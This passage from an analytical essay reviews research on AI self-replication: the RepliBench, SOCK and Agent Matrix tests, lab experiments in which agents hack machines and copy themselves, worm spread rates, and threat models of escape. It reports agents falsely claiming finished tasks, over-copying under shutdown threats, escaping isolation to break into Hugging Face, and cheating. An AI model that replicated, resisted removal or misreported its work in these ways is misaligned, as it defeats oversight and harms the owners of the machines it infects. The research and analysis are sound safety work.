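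| Replicating onto compute | Installing a working copy on other machines, in some tasks a copy that can do the same again | Weak |
| Persisting | Setting up agents that keep running, building a system to control a network of machines | Weak |

All the tasks ran in isolated environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. AISI expected the failures on the identity check to be temporary, because better image generators came out just after the tests.

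Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues also found in *RepliBench* that models could write self-propagating programs. Such a program can spread without the model that wrote it, so this skill matters as much for ordinary worms as for AI systems that copy themselves.

The main measure was pass@10, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it scored above 50% in nine families.

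For a single task, a pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a success rate of about 6.7% per attempt if the attempts are independent. An agent that had to complete four such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about once in 50,000 tries. With ten attempts at each, it would succeed about 6% of the time. The second figure is more realistic if the agent can recognise a failure and try again. It could probably fail ten times to open an account and still continue, but one failed attempt to take a model's weights might alert the developer.

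The scores can also be too low. Models sometimes reported finishing a task they hadn't started, or refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated. Others skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or stopped early despite instructions not to. A developer can't tell from the score alone whether an agent was unable to do a task or avoided it.

AISI claims only that a model probably can't replicate autonomously if it can't do all the benchmark's component tasks. Even a model that can do them all might fail to combine them.

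### Later scores

By the summer of 2025, two models had success rates above 60% on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best model from early 2023 scored below 5% on the same 11. These figures aren't directly comparable with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result of above 50% on 15 of 20 families, because they are overall success rates and cover fewer evaluations.

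The best models were still much better at getting money and computers than at installing themselves on those computers and staying there. An overall average doesn't show this difference, which matters when every stage has to succeed. Suppose one model succeeds 60% of the time in each of four stages, while another always succeeds in the first two and succeeds 20% of the time in each of the last two. Both average 60%, but the first would complete all four stages about 13% of the time and the second 4%.

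AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anybody noticing. The tasks were also simplified versions of the real actions.

AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no later scores for the suite by Black and colleagues. The published results are therefore more than a year old, and current agents would almost certainly do better. AISI reported in mid-2026 that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators give them more computing power, so any future rise in scores could come partly from larger computing budgets as well as from better models.

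### SOCK

*SOCK* covers simpler skills than RepliBench. Its five tasks are copying the agent's code within a folder, starting a new process, keeping a process running after its parent ends, scheduling regular restarts, and copying the code to a neighbouring container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate machine.

The benchmark has two scales, each from 0 to 5. The replication scale runs from copying a file to spreading across networks, and the persistence scale runs from stopping when the parent process ends to surviving in the hardware. Its five tasks go no higher than level 2 on either scale, so the benchmark can't show whether a model could reach level 3.

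Eight models tried five tasks each, apparently once per task, and passed 26 of the 40 attempts (65%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks. GPT-5 and three Claude models each passed only two, which is surprising for such simple programming tasks. These models may have refused some tasks or misunderstood the instructions, but the results don't distinguish such failures from a lack of skill.

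An agent could also pass two of the tasks without replicating, by starting or scheduling a harmless program instead of a copy of itself. By default, the containers had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of any of these models, so a copied agent would still have depended on a model running elsewhere.

The designers ranked the models by an "R-score" (unrelated to the reproduction number R), which combines success with speed, stealth, resource use and other factors. It is a geometric mean over the five tasks, so one or two very low scores can pull down the whole result. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every task but scored only 7.58, probably because it was slow and used too many resources on two of them.

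Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and shared the top R-score of 52.76, which is higher than the published formula allows. A failed task can earn at most half the maximum for a passed one, and each task involves at most one generation of copies, so a model that fails three tasks can score at most about 51. The number of tasks passed is therefore more reliable than the R-score.

### Ability and inclination

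RepliBench and SOCK are capability tests, which measure whether an agent can do something when told to. Propensity tests measure whether it does so unprompted. An agent launched by a criminal needs only the capability to copy itself, but one that copies itself unprompted must also have the propensity.

The 2023 researchers separated ability from inclination by overriding the agent's refusals. In one run of the email task, they did this for ten actions, about 6% of the total. Other researchers have since built tests of inclination. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes one called PropensityBench, which has 5,874 scenarios that test what models would do if they had dangerous abilities. Self-proliferation is one of its four subjects.

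Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents copy themselves when overloaded. They told each agent that it was a service running on a cluster (a group of machines managed together) and had to keep its workload at a healthy level. Requests then piled up. The instructions didn't mention copying, but the agent could start more copies of itself using Kubernetes, a common program for managing clusters. Three copies were enough to handle the load.

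Of the 21 model versions, 18 started a copy in at least one of their ten trials. Adding copies is the normal response to a heavy load, and cluster software can do it automatically without a language model, so copying isn't alarming in itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted the trials in which an agent started more copies than it needed. Qwen-2.5-72b did so in all ten of its trials. Claude Sonnet 4 also copied itself in every trial but never started more copies than it needed.

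In this scenario, 14 of the 21 versions started too many copies at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. The claim by Zhang and colleagues that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication therefore depends on a generous definition of "pronounced".

Starting too many copies doesn't have to come from a tendency to spread. When the small model Qwen3-8b reasoned before acting, its reasoning included the possibility that a new copy might not be ready yet, and it checked before adding another. Without reasoning, it was more likely to add several at once. Where reasoning made a difference, it reduced the number of trials with too many copies, but only by two or three out of ten.

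A model with eight billion weights was capable enough for this task, although Kubernetes handled most of the copying process. Qwen3-8b started a copy in eight or nine trials out of ten, whereas Llama-3.1-8b, which is about the same size, never did.

In another test, the researchers told four agents not to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in two trials, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped completely. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 still started copies in all ten trials.

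When researchers added a threat to shut down any agent that failed, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two, and started too many copies in two trials instead of none. With only ten trials, such a small change could easily be chance, though the researchers take it as evidence that a threat to an agent's survival can override restrictions.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simplified and compare them to crash tests. They argue that the set-up resembles how individual developers and small teams run agents, often with full access to a cluster and no approval process. This is a reasonable defence of the test as a measure of how agents manage resources, but the test is a weaker measure of spontaneous replication because starting copies was the obvious way to do the assigned job.

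### Services that keep shrinking

The second Agent Matrix scenario added an automated process that repeatedly removed copies of the agent's service, which the agent had been told to keep available. To succeed fully, the agent had to notice that this service would fail and set up a separate one, with at least three copies, that the process would not affect.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the same Shanghai laboratory, presents this scenario as a new experiment, but the figures match those that Zhang and colleagues published for the same 21 older models. The two sets of results should count as one experiment. Other parts of the paper cover newer models, such as GPT-5.2.

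Nearly all the agents noticed that copies were disappearing, and 18 of the 21 started new ones in at least one trial. Only seven agents set up a suitable separate service in any trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning did best, succeeding in seven of ten trials. Many others kept adding copies to the original service while the process removed them.

The researchers count this as an ineffective loop because the original service was due for deletion. In a population model, though, an agent that replaces copies as fast as they disappear keeps its numbers steady, at least until the process deletes the whole service.

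The agents behaved very differently in the two scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 never started too many copies under a heavy load, but did so in nine of ten trials when its service was shrinking. Qwen-2.5-72b started too many in ten trials under a heavy load and in none when its service was shrinking, so a developer who had run only the heavy-load test would have misjudged both models.

Other propensity tests are similarly sensitive to their set-up. Li and colleagues describe a study of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues goals its developers don't share. Removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. Li and colleagues also ran 12 models through four safety benchmarks, none of them about replication, and found no sign that the benchmarks produced similar safety rankings.

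Some of the surplus copies came from confusion. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working separate service, then created another when the old one kept shrinking. It had apparently taken the decline to mean that its first solution had failed.

The instructions also required the agent to keep its service running "despite these ongoing reductions", so an agent that set up a new service may have been doing what it was told. These results are therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist removal against its operators' wishes. They are compatible with AISI's finding at the end of 2025 that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

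### What counts as persistence

These benchmarks use the word "persistence" for quite different things, and some don't test it at all.

| Test | What the agent has to keep going | For how long | Is anyone removing it? | What the researchers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 ARA tasks | A program that restarts after a crash or reboot | Each restart has to happen within five minutes | No | One agent |
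| RepliBench | A lasting installation, or control of a network of machines | Long periods by definition, but the example task requires a system that meets a specification | AISI describes no active defender | Mostly one agent, with two generations in one family of tasks |
| SOCK | A process that outlives its parent or restarts on a schedule | Beyond the end of the parent process | No, a monitor only records events | One copy |
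| Agent Matrix, heavy load | Nothing, since the aim is to reduce the load | Not tested | No | All the copies one agent starts |
| Agent Matrix and the Shanghai report, shrinking service | A service that stays available | Until a separate service is running | Yes, an automatic process | All the copies one agent starts |

In the 2023 version, all four agents failed the restart task. One, built on Claude, wrote a restart program that wouldn't have worked, then tried to test it by stopping a program it mistook for the one it was running on. The researchers had set up that program as a stand-in, and stopping the real one would have shut the agent down for good.

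In the 2023 tasks and SOCK, persistence means roughly what engineers want from any reliable service, that it restarts by itself after a crash. Slammer couldn't do this, but it lasted for years by reinfecting machines. An agent could therefore fail every restart task and still belong to a population that persists, as long as its copies spread quickly enough.

Of these tests, only the shrinking service has a clear removal process, and it is very limited because it reduces one service and doesn't look for copies elsewhere. All the copies also run on a single cluster, a control point where an administrator could find the new service in a list and delete it. Li and colleagues examined RepliBench and five other benchmarks of autonomy and control, and note that all six run in isolated environments, where researchers can likewise stop everything at once.

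A worm spreads when its copies make further copies, so counting the copies an agent starts isn't enough to show that it can spread this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest total in the shrinking-service test, with 90 surplus copies over ten trials, but the researchers counted only the copies the original agent ordered and didn't measure whether those copies made more. RepliBench's recursive task comes closer to measuring the reproduction number R, because it tests whether a copy can make a working copy of its own. None of these benchmarks has produced an estimate of R.

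## Laboratory tests in which language models replicated end to end

An end-to-end test, unlike the component tests of Black and colleagues, requires an agent to complete every step of replication and produce a working copy. Four groups of researchers have published such tests since 2025. Agents succeeded in all of them, but each group made part of the task easier, and some copies ran on a different model from the one that made them.

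### Copying to a machine that is already available

Pan and colleagues tested 32 AI systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. The smallest models that succeeded had 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. Over hundreds of trials, systems with generally more capable models replicated better. Some systems coped with missing software or hardware, and some copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. Both findings come from individual cases, so they don't show how often this would happen.

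Critics object that the task was easy. The systems already had access to the machine that received the copy, so they didn't have to break into it or pay for it. They mainly had to copy files, start programs and deal with error messages, which is routine work for a system administrator. A short script can do much of this, and an agent has an advantage only when something unexpected happens.

Critics are right that the task was easy, but an easy task can still show progress. In ARC Evals' 2023 tests, no agent managed to set up an open-weight model on a rented server, even though the best agents used GPT-4. Two years later, a model that fits on a home computer could get a copy of itself running, although the two tasks weren't identical. In the population model, the rate of new copies depends on how often an agent reaches a new machine and how often it then succeeds in copying itself. Pan and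 colleagues tested only the copying.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities of AI systems, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In its tests, an agent had to find a weakness in another machine, break in and leave a working copy of itself there. The researchers deliberately made the targets vulnerable in four different ways.

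| Model that ran the agent | Success rate | Model that the agent installed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | An open-weight Qwen model |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | An open-weight Qwen model |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | An open-weight Qwen model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | An open-weight Qwen model |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6% to 19% | Itself |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | Itself |

Anthropic's models improved from 6% to 81% in about a year, and OpenAI's from 0% to 33%. These models are closed, so the agents had no access to the weights. The agents instead installed a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with a copy of their instructions and supporting software. The new agent therefore ran on Qwen and was only as good as Qwen at the next break-in.

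If Claude Opus 4.6 starts an outbreak, its 81% success rate applies only to the copies it makes itself. Suppose its copies succeed 33% of the time, like the better of the two Qwen models. If every agent gets one attempt, the chance of an unbroken line of five generations is 0.81 × 0.33⁴, or about 1%. If every agent instead gets ten attempts at similarly weak machines before somebody removes it, each Qwen agent leaves 3.3 copies on average, and the population grows. Estimating R, the reproduction number, therefore requires the number of attempts as well as the success rate per attempt.

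The results for Qwen are more relevant to how little intelligence replication needs, because those models copied themselves. The one with 27 billion weights ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip, and did as well as GPT-5.4. It did better than the older Qwen model with 122 billion weights, so a few months of improvement in training apparently mattered more than size. Palisade's researchers also found that a successful copy could copy itself to another target.

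### A week on a network of 33 machines

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* studied a whole population instead of single attempts. Jonas Guan and colleagues built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU). They released it on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, which they had seeded with weaknesses common in real companies. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days, and nobody helped the worm.

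In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them (62% of the network). The longest line of copies reached seven generations, and the average run reached about five. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses identified.

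Once the worm controlled a machine, it managed to copy itself there 88% of the time (20.4 out of 23.1). The earlier steps were harder. For illustration, suppose that a single attempt has an 80% chance of identifying a weakness, a 53% chance of then exploiting it and an 88% chance of then leaving a copy. The chance of getting through all three steps is

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 37%.

Each step works more often than not, but a full attempt would succeed only 37% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 60% after two attempts, 75% after three and 90% after five. A worm that can keep trying for a week without penalty can therefore take over most of a small network, even with quite unreliable agents. The low success rate would matter much more on a network where a failed attempt alerts an administrator.

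Growing from one machine to about 20 in a week takes a little over four doublings, or an average of one about every 38 hours. The language-model worm probably spread faster at the beginning, when more of the machines were still uninfected. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, but it repeated the same attack, while the language-model worm's agents had to work out an attack on each new machine.

In return, the worm could attack targets that its makers hadn't prepared it for. In the experiment, it used public security notices to exploit three weaknesses that became public only in 2026, after its model had been trained. Conficker's creators had to release new versions to give their worm new ways of spreading. A worm that can learn of new weaknesses by itself could keep finding machines to infect after its makers had gone, though it would have to reach them before they received the patches that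 usually accompany such notices.

The worm also ran on the computing power of the machines it infected, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing and the worm, like Slammer, didn't need to earn money.

The worm could run its language model only on machines with a suitable GPU, and copies on weaker machines sent their questions to an infected machine that had one. Guan and colleagues say that removing any single machine would not stop the worm, which is true as long as it has infected several GPU machines. But the other copies depend on those machines, so they could no longer plan anything if defenders cleaned all of them. Many offices have hundreds of computers and few or no powerful GPUs, so cleaning the GPU machines might be much easier than cleaning the whole network.

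The worm also relied on software that the researchers wrote around its model. Small models know fewer technical facts than large ones, lose track of what they have found and repeat failed attempts. The software compensated for these faults and supplied information when the model needed it. The researchers suspect that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information, and that their reasoning was already good enough. If so, a replicator's makers can put part of the intelligence it needs into ordinary software written in advance, and a test of the model alone would underestimate what the replicator can do.

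Guan and colleagues left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect and built in others to contain it. They also withheld design details and restricted access to the code. These precautions were sensible, but they make it harder for other researchers to find out how much the surrounding software contributed.

### Cheap devices

A worm that needs GPUs can run on only a limited number of machines. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, researchers at Anthropic, asked whether AI models could spread over much cheaper hardware, such as television boxes and smart ovens. They tested separately whether such devices can run a capable model, whether a small model can set up another one on unfamiliar hardware, and whether an agent can do everything needed to spread.

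For the first, the researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes at about $55 each. A box had only 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a model with 26 billion weights, so each box held part of the model. Together they produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, the researchers divided up the model themselves. The result therefore shows that such hardware can run the model, but not that a model could have arranged it.

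In the second experiment, a model with nine billion weights got a different language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. 量子位 identifies the installer as Qwen3.5-9B and the installed model as Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of similar size. Getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine can take a human programmer hours, so this is an impressive result for such a small model. But a copy that runs on Llama may be less able to keep replicating than the model that made it. Llama 3.1 8B never started a copy in the overload tests by Zhang and colleagues.

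In the third experiment, the researchers tested replication end to end by planting a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed the spread and reached all eight devices in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to 量子位. If these counts include the starting device, the worm made 34 of 35 possible copies. Five trials on one small network are not many, though, and four complete successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%.

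No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

Even GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself. It was too large for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). The model it installed on them was again Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread at once, so this worm had the kind of control point that a replicator on household devices is supposed to lack. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

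### Notes from earlier attempts

In a variation on the set-up experiment, each new attempt by Qwen3.5-9B received the notes that earlier attempts had left. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time. Later generations succeeded between 61% and 84% of the time, according to 量子位, although the model's weights stayed the same.

The researchers also let the small model ask a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice. Unlike a record of past failures, this didn't help, apparently because the small model didn't understand its problems well enough to ask useful questions.

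In Tierra and Avida, a program could improve only through random mutations, most of which did harm. Notes let a population keep what one of its members has learnt, so it can improve within a few generations. If the set-up step limits how fast a population spreads, raising that step's success rate from 45% to 84% multiplies the population's R by almost 1.9. A population with an R of 0.6, which would soon die out, would then have an R of 1.1 and grow.

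It is harder to say how much of this would carry over to a real outbreak. If the later generations worked on the same types of device as the earlier ones, the notes contained solutions to problems that earlier generations had already met. They would help less on new types. The copies would also need some way to share notes, and wrong notes could spread along with useful ones. Still, household devices come in a limited number of models, so the copies might well keep encountering the same ones.

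### Were the targets too soft?

The main objection to all four lines of work is that the researchers removed, in different ways, the obstacles that would stop a real replicator.

| Test | What the researchers made easier | What the copies ran on | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The system could already use the second machine | The original model | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
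| Palisade | The targets were deliberately weak | The original model if it was open, otherwise Qwen | 81% of attempts, or 33% for a model that copied itself |
| Guan and colleagues | The network had many known weaknesses, and extra software supported the model | The original model, on machines with a GPU | 62% of machines in a week |
| Zhou and Freeman | The devices required no login, and the directing model had its own server | Llama 3.1 8B | All eight devices in four of five trials |

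Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project and runs the software company CIQ, made the objection to the Anthropic study most sharply. He noted that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread and that the researchers had deliberately left the devices unprotected. According to Nolan, Kurtzer concluded that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its headline suggested. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher, and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more favourable and saw the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

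Kurtzer's complaint about the instructions is the weakest of the three. The study tested what models can do, not what they are inclined to do, and a criminal could give an agent the same instruction.

The missing login is more serious. Zhou and Freeman accept this and call their result an upper bound on real-world success. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise described the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. How much the upper bound overstates the danger depends on how many real devices are equally exposed. For unprotected television boxes like those that Kimwolf infected, the test may be close to reality once a program can reach them. But Kimwolf's operators first had to find a way into home networks, whereas in the Anthropic test all eight devices were on the same network as the worm.

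The objection is stronger against the tests that imitate company networks. On the network that Guan and colleagues built, the worm identified almost as many weaknesses as there were machines. If only one machine in ten had a weakness and the worm did equally well against those, it would reach about two of 33 machines instead of 20. It could still spread in a large company, but it would spend most of its time on machines it couldn't enter, and security staff would have longer to notice it. The worm could also use newly published weaknesses, so a network that is well patched this month may be vulnerable next month.

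Defenders are also likely to use AI agents to find weaknesses before attackers do and to clean up infected machines. The Decoder's report on Palisade's work calls the future balance between attack and defence an open question. It is particularly open for neglected devices such as television boxes, because an agent can write a patch but somebody still has to install it, and many makers of these boxes don't offer updates.

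The target machines were easy to break into, which limits what anyone can infer about the speed and size of a real outbreak. It casts little doubt on the finding that models can carry out the whole sequence against vulnerable machines. Older worms also needed vulnerable machines, and there were enough of them to keep Slammer and Conficker spreading for years.

### The cost of carrying a model

A second objection is that a worm relying on a language model has to take the model with it, and models are large, slow and conspicuous. This would be a problem even if every machine on the internet were unprotected. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives file size as one reason why copying a model's weights is hard, and looks instead at agents that copy only a few text files and use a model that runs elsewhere. Those agents don't have to take the model with them, but whoever runs it can cut them off.

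To see how much a model's size matters, suppose an infected machine can upload 20 megabits per second, a decent speed for a home. The table uses two bytes per weight for full versions and half a byte for compressed ones, except for the smallest model, where it uses the actual file size.

| What the worm has to send | Size | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 0.00015 seconds |
| A model with 1 billion weights, compressed | 768 megabytes | 5 minutes |
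| 8 billion weights, compressed | 4 gigabytes | 27 minutes |
| 26 billion weights, compressed | 13 gigabytes | 1.4 hours |
| 26 billion weights, full | 52 gigabytes | 6 hours |
| 5 trillion weights, full | 10 terabytes | 46 days |

The sceptics are right about the largest models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thought it wasn't currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because it needs so many resources. He was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up the kinds of attack they already make.

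Part of this argument does not hold for small models. The models that copied themselves in the tests had between 14 and 122 billion weights or fitted on one GPU, and sending a compressed model with 14 billion weights would take less than an hour. That is slow for a worm but not prohibitive, since Conficker took two years to reach its peak.

A transfer of several gigabytes is still easy to see. 量子位 reports that Zhou and Freeman suggest watching for such transfers as a defence, and adds that an internet provider could tell at a glance if a television box suddenly moved that much data. The history of Conficker suggests that many providers wouldn't do much about it, though they may well be able to spot it. In a company with its own security staff, visible traffic would probably lead to faster removal.

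### Slow models and short-lived copies

The model also has to generate text before the worm can spread further. At 0.39 tokens per second, writing 20,000 tokens takes about 14 hours, and planning and setting up a new copy might well take more than that. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that a replicator on such devices would take days to double.

Whether this is too slow depends on how long each copy lasts. If the number of copies would double every three days with no removals, each copy makes about 0.23 new ones per day and has to last 4.3 days on average for R to reach 1. The average copy of Mozi, the botnet of routers and cameras, lasted about two days by the lower estimate. At that rate of loss, the AI replicator would have an R of 0.46 and die out. If its copies lasted nine days, as Mozi's did on devices seen spreading it repeatedly, R would be 2.1. If people removed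 copies as slowly as they removed the second Kelihos botnet, the average copy would last four months and R would be about 28.

A slow replicator can do very well on machines that nobody cleans or restarts, but it can fail on machines where a restart removes it. On those machines, speed can matter more than intelligence, as it did for the Slammer worm.

Dividing a model among several devices makes the problem worse. If 15 boxes each hold a part of the model and each infection lasts nine days on average, the first box drops out after about 14 hours on average. By then the model would have written about 20,000 tokens, and it stops unless another box takes over the missing part. Unplugging one box can therefore stop the group it belongs to, although, as 量子位 writes, it would make no difference to a large network as a whole.

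In an outbreak as large as Kimwolf, two million boxes in groups of 15 would run about 133,000 copies of the model, according to the same article. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second per copy, they would produce about 52,000 tokens per second. The article gives a total of 80,000, which would require 0.6 tokens per second from each copy, and equates it with the output of 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. By that conversion, 52,000 tokens per second is the output of 26 chips.

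Even this total is probably too high for an outbreak in real homes, because the experiment's 15 boxes were on one local network and few households own 15 television boxes. Groups spread over several homes would have to exchange data over the internet after every step, which would slow them down. Two million hijacked boxes would offer about as much computing power as a few dozen chips, which a small company can rent. The exact total hardly changes the conclusion that such a population could be hard to remove even with little capacity for reasoning.

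### How much model fits on a cheap device

A model that fits on a single device avoids the delays and losses of one split across several. In October 2026, Saxton tried this on the small computer that controls the lights at his home, which has 4 gigabytes of memory, as much as one of the television boxes. He installed a compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion weights. It wrote about 13 tokens per second, more than 30 times as fast as the model on the 15 boxes, while the computer kept doing its normal work.

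The model was less impressive at following instructions. Saxton gave it six prompts with eight checks in total, and it passed six of the checks. It kept to three simple rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33%. But it wrapped one command in formatting that he had forbidden, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices. An agent that gets each step right 75% of the time and can't correct its mistakes would complete a 20-step task about 0.3% of the time.

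Eight checks on one evening can't establish a reliable error rate, and setting up a copy is a different task from controlling lights. But the test does show the trade-off between a model's ability and the memory it needs. Saxton also had a version with four billion weights, which he expected to do better, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the computer had only 3 free. On someone else's device, a model that used nearly all the memory would make the device slow or unusable, and the owner might restart it or throw it away. Users similarly got rid of the Jerusalem virus because Windows wouldn't start.

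The smallest model known to have copied itself has 14 billion weights, and it succeeded at the easiest of the four tests. It would take up about 7 gigabytes when compressed, so personal computers and many servers can hold it, but a $55 television box can't. Saxton's conclusion that computing power is no longer the hard part is therefore true for running some model on a cheap device, but so far not for running one that can replicate.

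### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close quickly. They tracked how fast small open-weight models had improved and estimated that a model with fewer than 30 billion weights would match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, and it assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate. They think small replicators that carry their own weights might be possible soon after.

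Other results make the forecast look plausible. In Palisade's test in May, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights copied itself in a third of its attempts, and the worm built by Guan and colleagues spread for several generations using a model that fits on one GPU. In the Anthropic study, however, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed the process. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Palisade's agents installed their copies on hardware suited to language models, and Guan's worm had a lot of supporting software, whereas the Anthropic test used devices that are awkward for any model. The smallest model that can replicate depends on the machines and the software around it, so there is no single number of weights at which replication becomes possible.

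The simplest check of the forecast would be to repeat the test on the eight imitation devices with the best models under 30 billion weights. The forecast would be correct if one of them reached all eight as often as GLM-5.2 did. The directing model could then be small enough to run on an infected personal computer instead of a separate server. But a compressed model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes, almost four times the memory of one of the television boxes. A replicator that runs entirely on cheap household devices would need either considerably smaller models with the same ability or devices with more memory.

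## Threat models, expert surveys and incidents outside the laboratory

Nobody has published results from releasing a self-copying AI agent onto the internet to see how long it lasts, so researchers have to use threat models to reason about what would happen. A threat model describes how an ability could lead to harm, and sometimes estimates how likely or severe that harm would be.

### From escape to a lasting population

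*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders could spot a rogue AI from public traces, describes one chain of events that ends in significant harm. An agent escapes its developer by copying itself out or deceiving its overseers, or because someone steals the model. It then accumulates computing power, money, labour and other resources until it does the harm. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, an agent in a company's research systems realises that an upcoming evaluation may lead to its shutdown.

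*The AI Risk Spectrum* cites 2024 work by METR in its warning about loss of control. It also argues from evolution that copies better at avoiding detection, earning money or resisting interference will displace the rest, until the population consists of systems optimised for survival and spread.

Selection of this kind needs a population that already lasts. If R is 0.8, a single founder leads to an average of five copies, including itself, before the line dies out. Selection can do very little with so few copies, although many separate releases would give more chances for a variant that spreads better to appear. Computers also copy files almost perfectly, so most of the variation would have to come from agents changing their own notes or software. Evolution could well make an established population harder to remove, but it doesn't explain how the population would get established.

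People who worry about rogue replication can argue that AI systems about as capable as humans would be hard to shut down completely, even if governments made a concerted effort. This is a weaker claim than that the agents could take over the world. The main counterargument is that such systems need scarce chips, which governments could control more tightly once they saw the threat. A compressed model with five trillion weights takes up 2.5 terabytes, so each copy would need about four servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sellers could check who buys such servers, though checking everyone who rents one would be harder. A small model doesn't need such servers, so controls on chips would work best against the most intelligent replicators.

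An agent that copies itself on its own initiative faces barriers that a criminal's worm doesn't, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. For example, current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies nevertheless listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards.

METR has since studied rogue deployments inside AI companies, in which a model runs without permission on its developer's own computers. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses this 2026 work. Such a model would have excellent hardware and wouldn't need to copy its weights out of the company or pay for servers. The suggested motive is a mundane product of training, which rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. METR's agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.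 However, as long as rogue models stayed on the company's computers, the company could switch those computers off to stop them.

### Objections from security and economics

In 2024, Rohlf judged the likelihood of autonomous replication "extremely low in the short to medium term". An agent would have to either break into other people's computers or earn enough to rent its own, and Rohlf doubted that it could do either well enough.

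The doubts about breaking in rested partly on what models could do at the time. Rohlf wrote that no existing model could find and exploit software flaws in real time. Attackers also usually can't see inside the systems they target, so reliable attacks are expensive to develop. Any model that overcame this would help defenders too, and Rohlf expected defenders to gain more from AI than attackers.

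The first of these points is now out of date. The worm that Guan and colleagues built on a small open-weight model found and exploited weaknesses without help, although on a deliberately weak network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident supports Rohlf's view that an agent's escape from its own isolated environment was the more tangible short-term concern, although Rohlf had also considered keeping agents isolated fairly straightforward.

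The economic objections are harder to dismiss. Rohlf thought an agent could probably cover its running costs with legitimate online work, such as freelance writing or programming. A single reward for reporting a security flaw can reach tens of thousands of dollars, enough for several months of computing. But this income probably wouldn't pay for training new models, so the agent could keep running but wouldn't become much more capable. Crime can bring in more money, as the average ransom was about $5 million in 2024, but it draws attention from police and security researchers.

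Rohlf doesn't calculate how fast such a population could grow, but the population model makes this fairly easy. Suppose each copy earns w dollars a day, pays c for its computer and spends whatever is left on new copies, which cost s each to set up. It makes (w − c)/s new copies a day, so

R = (w − c)/(s × d),

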